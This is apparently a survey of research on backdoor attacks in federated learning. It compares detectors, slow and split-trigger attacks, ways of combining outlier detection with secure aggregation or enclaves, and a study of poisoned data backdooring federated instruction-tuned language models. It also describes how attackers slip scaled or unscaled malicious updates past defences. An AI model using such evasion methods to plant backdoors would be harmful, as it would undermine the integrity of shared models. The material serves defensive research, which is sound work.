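*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors on non-IID data. All 20 clients took part in every round, and four were malicious. The table gives the ranges across three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Snowball clusters updates, FLShield has trusted participants test them on held-out data, and FedSurrogate is the paper's own method.

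| Detector | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% |
| FLAME | 99.8–100% | 31.9% |
| AlignIns | 30.5–35% | 40–42% |
| FLShield | 12–12.5% | 5–9% |
| FedSurrogate | 99–99.8% | 5–9% |

FLAME's false alarms probably come from its clustering rule, which requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients. With 20 clients, the smallest such cluster has 11. If all 11 are honest, FLAME rejects the other 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31%. In *BackFed*, where rounds had ten clients, FLAME flagged 39.3% of updates in rounds with no malicious client. Keeping the smallest majority, six clients, would flag 40%. FLAME therefore seems to keep about the smallest majority it can, even when no client is malicious. In tests by Abacha and colleagues, FLAME's main-task accuracy averaged 83.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for plain averaging, and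 56.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.8%. Some of this loss may come from the noise that FLAME adds.

False alarms can also fall repeatedly on the same clients. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested a detector called FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Across six attacks, five clients' data accounted for 6.5% of honest participation but 33.2% of wrongful rejections. The server rejected 69.2% of updates trained on those data, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall. In a test with more uneven data, it rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19%. Those five had a fairly typical mix of image classes, so an operator could not easily have predicted which clients the server would reject most often. Main-task accuracy fell by only half a point in that test, but this average doesn't show how well the model works for the clients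 whose updates the server keeps rejecting.

### Giving suspects a second look

FedSurrogate reduces false alarms by checking suspects twice. The server first clusters clients using the layers where their updates differ most. It then scores the suspects' behaviour over several rounds and readmits some at a weight of 0.7. For the rest, it replaces only the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3. As in FeRA, an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy averaged 87.7%, 2.4 points below plain averaging.

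Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector to each client, so that it compares an unusual client with that client's own past. This suits hospitals better than phones, as do FedSurrogate's scores and other methods that rely on a client's history.

A server with clean reference data does not need a history. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) re-tested defences of this kind on three network-traffic datasets. A method that compares how models represent data internally gave higher and more consistent accuracy than FLTrust when client data differed strongly and many updates were poisoned. Its backdoor accuracy was also substantially lower than FLTrust's when client data differed severely or there were many malicious clients.

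### Malicious updates of ordinary size

An attacker who controls several clients in a round can split the scaling among them, and one who takes part in many rounds may not need to scale at all. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that five malicious clients in a round of 100 could reach 50% backdoor accuracy with updates whose norms looked ordinary.

*BackFed* compares a scaled attack in one round with an unscaled attack over 300 rounds. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server selected ten clients per round. The attacks began after the global model had converged. In the 300-round attack, malicious clients trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected them. The table shows backdoor accuracy for a fixed trigger, averaged over 30 rounds.

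| Aggregation rule | One round, scaled | 300 rounds, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 23.3% | 81.0% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% |

The trimmed mean and clipping almost eliminated the scaled attack but did little against the slow one, because an unscaled update has no extreme values to trim and little excess length to clip. Krum worked against the slow attack but not the scaled one. According to the benchmark, this was because several malicious clients sent scaled updates in the same round, and these were far from the honest updates but close to one another, which biased Krum towards them. A lone attacker, as in the running example, has no other malicious updates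 close to its own.

The robust learning rate reverses a parameter's update when too few clients agree on its direction. It resisted attack in both tests, but with no attack its main-task accuracy was only 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

Some rules did worse than plain averaging against the slow attack, but the comparison may not be fair. After the attack ended, backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging but only 20 under the trimmed mean. Raising the server's learning rate in the benchmark also made the backdoor take hold and fade faster, so the trimmed mean may have been running at a higher effective rate.

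The type of backdoor also mattered. Under Krum, backdoor accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, was 0.2% for a fixed trigger but 96.5% for a tail target. Triggers that the attacker optimised against the model reached 100% under nearly every defence on CIFAR-10. Such triggers already worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so part of their success came from a weakness in the clean model, which filtering updates can't remove.

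### Detectors change places between benchmarks

Among the detectors in *BackFed*, Multi-Krum did best on CIFAR-10. Against the slow attack with a fixed trigger, it caught 83% of malicious updates and reduced backdoor accuracy to 12.2%. But *BackFed* gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, which no real server has. This is also why it raised no false alarms in rounds without an attack. On FEMNIST, it caught only 26% of malicious updates even with this information. DeepSight, which inspects the behaviour of submitted models, caught 10% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on FEMNIST.

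FLAME caught 11.5% of malicious updates in the CIFAR-10 test, and only 4.1% of the updates it flagged were malicious. If it had flagged updates at random, about 15% of them would have been malicious, so the malicious updates must have looked more typical than the honest ones. Yet FLAME caught nearly every malicious client in the comparison by Abacha and colleagues. Malicious clients in that comparison took part in every round and trained for five passes over their data, while honest clients trained for two. This may have made the malicious clients easier to detect. A detection rate from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a different deployment.

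### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Many papers describe this as stronger and harder to detect than an attack with a complete trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated attacks and found that none had compared split and complete triggers with the same number of malicious clients. The split-trigger attacks usually had more malicious clients, so nobody could tell whether splitting the trigger or adding clients made the difference.

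A study of 875 training runs separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned, and the direction depended partly on how the pieces were arranged. In one scaled setting, a single attacker that acted four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers acting once each. The number of malicious updates that reached the model mattered most.

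Splitting didn't help updates get past the defences either. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients among 100, unscaled updates and the compact trigger layout that most earlier work used:

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy, complete trigger | Backdoor accuracy, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, complete / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5% / 4% |
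| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 22% / 17% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 64% / 58% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% / 100% |

On two simpler image datasets, the first three defences kept backdoor accuracy below 3% for both kinds of trigger. Here Multi-Krum used a fixed guess of two malicious clients per round, so its success did not depend on knowing the true number. The study covered only image classifiers and small visible patches, with five runs per configuration.

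Lian and colleagues also found that, in models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's backdoor accuracy. The figure was 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Researchers who test a defence only on the full trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works, although this did not happen with the repairs Lian and colleagues tried.

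### Catching slow attacks through their history

An attacker who plants a backdoor slowly has to submit malicious updates over many rounds, which gives the server more evidence. FedMAST keeps a record for each client and adds up small, consistent changes in the structure of that client's updates that would look harmless in a single round. Subramanian and colleagues tested it against an attack whose updates stay close to the honest direction, with three malicious clients among the ten in each round. FedMAST caught 99.7% of the malicious updates. Without the record of gradual changes, it caught 29.6%, and backdoor accuracy rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. With FLAME as the defense, the same attack reached 95% backdoor accuracy.

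FedMAST's detection came with a 23% false-alarm rate. It also needs persistent client identifiers, and it cannot reject a client for gradual changes alone until that client has appeared at least five times. In the main tests, it started with records from 50 rounds without an attack. In a test of a different attack, it started without those records, accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected all 98 that followed. Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers who return under new identities.

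### When poisoned clients are the majority

Methods that compare clients with one another treat the majority as normal. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this limitation on seven-billion-parameter language models. Ten clients trained the models to answer questions. All of them followed the protocol and none scaled its updates, but some unknowingly held poisoned examples, such as ones collected from public sources.

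When a tenth of each affected client's data was poisoned and there was no defence, backdoor accuracy rose from under 1% with one client in ten affected to over 60% with four in ten. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequency components of updates to find poisoned ones, kept backdoor accuracy near zero while most clients were clean, with main-task accuracy 1–2% lower on average. Both failed once most clients were affected. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median, let backdoor accuracy rise even while most clients were clean.

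Zhao and colleagues call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong because two of them worked well when fewer than half of the clients were affected. The clients' data were IID, though, which may have helped those defences by making clean updates more alike than they would be on phones. The paper recommends cleaning data better on the clients, which would work even when most of them are affected.

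Even when most clients are honest, random selection can also produce a round in which at least half the selected clients are malicious. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten, about 2.5% of rounds will contain at least five malicious clients, which is seven or eight rounds in 300.

### Noise that hides the difference

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that noise added to updates for privacy can mask the statistical differences that detectors rely on. A server can avoid this by inspecting the updates first and adding the noise to their total, but clients then have to trust it with their individual updates. The server can't rely on the noise to replace the detector. In Tusar and Sazid's network-traffic tests, differentially private training with ε between 0.3 and 16 reduced accuracy only slightly but did not stop the backdoor.

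### What detection still prevents

Outlier detection blocks the easiest attack, in which one client scales its update once and replaces the model. With the running example's norm threshold of 3.8, the attacker would need 53 turns instead of one to fully replace the model, even if honest training undid none of the attacker's progress.

An attacker with few clients would need many rounds to get 53 turns. The eight malicious clients in the word-prediction task would together get about one turn every hundred rounds, so 53 turns would take more than 5,000 rounds. The wait would be shorter if the backdoor started to work before full replacement. To finish in a single round of 100 clients, the attacker would need 53 malicious ones, enough to outnumber the honest clients and control the median that the threshold depends on.

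## Can outlier detection work together with secure aggregation?

Outlier detection can work with secure aggregation, but a server can't simply run both, because a detector compares individual updates and secure aggregation hides them. Designers have found four ways to combine them. The server can test the new global model instead of the updates, compare the summed updates from small groups of clients, compare individual updates while they are encrypted, or compare them inside a trusted execution environment. Each option sacrifices some privacy, requires a lot of computation or requires trust in a hardware maker.

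### Why comparing hidden updates takes so much work

A norm bound applies to each update separately, so a client can calculate the norm of its own update and prove that it is within the bound. Krum, medians and clustering depend on all clients' updates. No client knows the others' updates, so none can produce the proof alone, and the comparison has to run on hidden data.

Comparing updates with each other also takes more arithmetic than calculating their norms. For 100 updates to the 2.7-million-parameter image classifier of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, calculating every norm takes 270 million multiplications. Krum needs the distance between the updates in each of 4,950 pairs, which takes about 13 billion multiplications. A coordinate-wise median needs 2.7 million separate sorts of 100 values.

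Sorting is especially slow on hidden data. An ordinary program can compare two numbers by looking for the first digit that differs, then stop. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* explains that a program working on hidden numbers often can't stop early, because where it stopped would reveal something about them, so it has to do the worst-case amount of work every time.

### Testing the new global model

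With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the updates, but a fully scaled update can still stand out in it. Late in training in the running example, the average of the honest updates has a norm of about 0.2. A fully scaled backdoor update raises this to about 2, so the server could notice the jump and discard the round. But this test is weak, because scaling the backdoor update by a factor of 10 raises the norm only to about 0.28, and early in training the honest average can itself have a norm near 2.

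*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) instead tests how the new model behaves. In each round, the server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new global model and the last 21 models it accepted. Each client runs the models on its own labelled data and measures, for every class, how often each model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.

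Honest training changes these error rates gradually, while a new backdoor tends to change them abruptly for one or a few classes. The client compares the latest change with earlier ones using the local outlier factor, a score of how isolated a point is relative to its neighbours. If the score is above the recent average, the client votes to reject the model. The server goes back to the previous model if it counts five or more such votes.

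Andreina and colleagues tested this against model replacement by a single client, with ten clients training in each round. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voting clients had such pictures, yet they caught every attack and rejected only 2–3% of clean models. A server that tested the models without the clients, on its own data, also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of clean models. On handwritten characters, the clients made no mistakes, although that attack was easier to notice because it mislabelled an entire class. When the clients received 11 past models instead of 21, they missed every attack on the characters.

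The variation in clients' data makes updates hard to compare, but it helps with this test. An attacker can check that its backdoor doesn't disturb the error rates on its own data, but it can't check this on other clients' data. When the attacker in the CIFAR-10 test took this precaution, the clients and the server voting together still caught every attempt, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of three configurations.

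Malicious clients can also vote. In the hardest cases, up to half of the honest voters misjudged the model, so Andreina and colleagues calculate that a panel of ten can tolerate at most three malicious clients.

Clients give up little privacy, because each reveals only its vote. The main burden is downloading past models. At about 10 MB per model, each voting client had to download about 200 MB, which compression could reduce to about 20 MB. A client that returns often can download just the models it has missed, but a phone that takes part only twice during training would need the full set each time.

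Rejecting a round also discards the honest clients' work, and the vote doesn't identify the attacker. Malicious clients could hold up training by repeatedly sending obviously bad updates, as they could with protocols that abort when a proof fails. The experiments covered only sudden attacks by model replacement. An attacker who changes the model slightly in every round might never cause an unusual jump in error rates, and a backdoor on rare inputs might barely affect those rates.

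### Comparing the totals of small groups

The server can split 100 clients into ten groups of ten, run secure aggregation within each group, and compare the ten totals. SAFELearning, a 2021 proposal for detecting backdoors under secure aggregation, divides clients into random groups for this purpose.

In the running example, the honest updates each have norm 2 and are at right angles to each other, so the sum of ten has norm 2 × √10, or about 6.3. If a group includes the fully scaled update, its total has a norm of about 200, which is far too large for the nine honest updates to hide. The last column of the table shows the scaling factor at which a group's total has twice the norm of an honest total.

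| Clients per group | Groups | Norm of an honest total | Norm with the scaled update | Factor that doubles the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 200 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 200 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 200 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 14 | 200 | 12.3 |

If the server rejected any group total with more than twice the norm of an honest total, an attacker in a group of ten could scale its update by a factor of up to 5.6 and move the global model by 0.11. Full replacement requires a move of 2. A norm bound of 3 on each update would limit the move to 0.03. Checking small groups also works early in training, because even if all honest updates pointed the same way, the total of ten would have a norm of only 20, a tenth of the norm of the group with the scaled update.

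Smaller groups protect privacy less. If a rare word affects the total of a group of ten, the server can narrow the source to ten people instead of 100. A server that secretly controls nine clients in a group can subtract their updates and recover the tenth. Differentially private training also becomes noisier, because each group's total needs as much noise as the single total did. Adding ten independently noisy totals gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much noise in the new model.

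Grouping also makes several attackers harder to resist. The median of 100 individual updates can withstand up to 49 malicious clients, but the median of ten group totals can fail if five groups contain one malicious client each. If the server rejects a group instead, it discards up to nine honest updates to exclude a single malicious update. It could reshuffle the groups each round and look for clients that keep appearing in rejected groups, but this works only if the same clients return often.

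### Running the comparison on encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, which is enough to calculate or closely approximate any detection rule, but it is very slow. Partially homomorphic encryption is much faster but supports only one of the two operations, and a server that can only add encrypted numbers can't calculate distances or medians.

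Other systems divide the calculation between several parties. Nguyen and colleagues designed a private version of FLAME in which two servers jointly cluster and clip the updates without either server seeing them. In the BaFFLe paper, Andreina and colleagues, one of whom also worked on FLAME, describe this private version, under FLAME's earlier name FLguard, as requiring "considerable and costly changes" to federated learning. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lists several similar systems. BREA and ByzSecAgg use joint calculation for rules like Multi-Krum, while ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption to compare the directions of updates.

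Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, avoid comparing clients with one another. They use FLTrust, which compares each update with a reference update from the server. A client that receives the reference can make this comparison itself and prove the result. Each round has four steps:

1. One server calculates the reference update and sends it to every client.
2. Each client calculates its own trust score, rescales its update to the reference's norm and multiplies it by the score, all of which the server does in ordinary FLTrust. It then encrypts the result and the score, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it did all this correctly.
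3. A second server, which doesn't have the decryption key, checks the proofs. It adds up the encrypted updates and the encrypted scores of the clients that pass.
4. The first server decrypts the two totals and divides the total update by the total score.

As in ordinary FLTrust, the rescaling cancels any scaling factor, and a client that skips this step can't produce a valid proof.

The attacker can still choose the update's direction. Fan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary malicious update would get a low score and have little influence, but every client receives the reference update, so an attacker knows which direction earns a high score and doesn't have to send an arbitrary one. They did not test any attacks and measured only time and data traffic. FLTrust's earlier success against scaled backdoors should mostly carry over, because the formula is the same.

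On a model with 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds for a fully homomorphic version in which the server computed the scores. With 304,000 parameters and only two clients, a round took 166 seconds, almost all spent on encryption and decryption. Each client uploaded 128 MB, roughly 100 times the size of an unencrypted update. At that rate, a client would need about 11 minutes to encrypt an update to the 2.7-million-parameter image classifier and would upload 1.1 GB.

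The reported time to produce a proof is surprisingly short, at 8 seconds for 304,000 parameters. The proof covers the encryption, which took 76 seconds, and proving a calculation correct normally takes much longer than doing it.

The two servers must not collude, because together they could decrypt individual updates. The second server could also help a malicious client by accepting a false proof.

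### Proving that the server filtered correctly

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, the server receives every update unencrypted, filters out suspicious ones, and proves to clients and outside auditors that it followed the published rule. The proof hides the individual updates from the auditors and also hides which clients the server rejected. This scheme therefore doesn't replace secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

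The server keeps the clients whose vectors have a cosine similarity to the average above a threshold, then averages those vectors. This filter is practical to prove because it compares each client's vector only with the average, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of clients. Medians and Krum would require far larger proofs, because medians involve sorting and Krum computes the distance between every pair of vectors.

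This simple filter performed well against six attacks, none of them a scaled backdoor. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for FLAegis, a more elaborate filter that is impractical to prove. The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and were hundreds of megabytes in size.

However, a scaled update could get through, because the server ignores length when it compares vectors but restores the original lengths before averaging the ones it accepts. How much an attacker could scale depends on whether clients submit updates or whole models, and the paper uses the two terms interchangeably. Scaling doesn't affect the comparison if clients submit updates, but if they submit whole models, it makes the attacker's model point in a different direction from the others. In the running example, where the global model has a norm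 of 100, the similarity threshold of 0.903 from the paper's timing tests would reject scaling factors above about 24. An attacker could still move the model about a quarter of the way to full replacement in one round.

A norm bound would fix this with little extra work. Each client already commits to its vector's norm as a separate number, so it would only have to prove that this number is below a limit.

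### Filtering inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets a program read individual updates while hiding them from the company that operates the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design. Each phone encrypts its upload and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A service called the ledger, which also runs in an enclave, holds the decryption keys and releases them only to enclaves running a program the policy allows. Before uploading, the phone checks a statement, signed by the ledger's processor, that identifies the ledger's code.

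Once the program has decrypted the updates, it can clip them or calculate medians and distances without homomorphic encryption or proofs from clients, and then release only the result. This makes filtering possible in principle, but Eichner and colleagues don't describe an outlier filter or test the design against scaled updates. They discuss Sybil attacks, in which someone creates many fake clients, but the attacker they consider is a server operator who uses the fakes to isolate a real person's data.

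Their design does limit each client's contribution to analytics (collecting statistics rather than training a model). When phones report how often items occur, the program caps the number of items each phone can report, the count for each item, the sum of the counts and their Euclidean norm.

Limits of this kind also fit differential privacy better than outlier detection does. Eichner and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee holds under any processing that handles each user's data separately, but processing that mixes users' data can break it. A filter that compares clients mixes their data, because one client's update can determine whether the filter accepts another's. The privacy calculation would have to account for that influence, whereas clipping each update to a fixed norm doesn't introduce it.

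An enclave can also leak information through its pattern of memory use, which an operator may be able to watch even though the contents are encrypted. AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves, on which Google built its system, don't prevent this. If a filter skips the updates it rejects, the pattern could reveal which clients sent them. The program could hide the pattern by doing the same work for every update, but that would bring back some of the overhead of filtering encrypted data.

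Users also have to trust the companies that make the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the machine and flaws in the processor from the scope of their design. They argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the system. In 2026, Daly and colleagues noted that enclaves still had known security limitations.

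An enclave doesn't automatically allow filtering. In Meta's training system, Papaya, the enclave handles the random seeds that clients use to mask their updates, not the updates, so it can't compare them. Intel's OpenFL can put enclaves on the clients instead. The server can then check that each client ran the approved training code, which prevents the client from scaling its update afterwards. This could suit hospitals or banks, but Eichner and colleagues note that enclaves aren't widely available on phones.

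### From analytics to training

Google first used its enclave system for analytics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) described how Gboard used it to find common words missing from the keyboard's dictionary, including 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. The program in the enclave limits the number of words each phone can contribute before adding up the counts, so a phone can't exceed the limit by running altered software. In October, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) described analytics on how people use generative AI features on their devices. In December, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) still described model training as a promising future use.

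In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Gboard models were training in production on the successor system described at the start. The 2024 design would have let phones keep calculating their own updates, but in this system they upload only encrypted data, so they have no update to scale. Clipping also moves into the enclaves, so malicious phones can no longer skip it. They can still upload poisoned data, including data for a backdoor on rare inputs.

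Daly and colleagues present the new system as improving privacy, accuracy and the range of phones that can take part, not as a defence against malicious clients. An enclave failure would also do more harm in this system, because an intruder could read the training data itself instead of updates calculated from it.

Combining enclaves with secure aggregation can reduce that risk. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) announced a Google analytics system that does this. According to a summary of the announcement, sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), individual data never appear in any server's memory, "not even within the hardware-protected perimeters". This protects users even if someone breaks into the enclave, but it also prevents code in the enclave from comparing or clipping individual contributions.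 A training system that used the same design and let phones calculate their own updates would again need each phone to prove that its update is within the norm bound.
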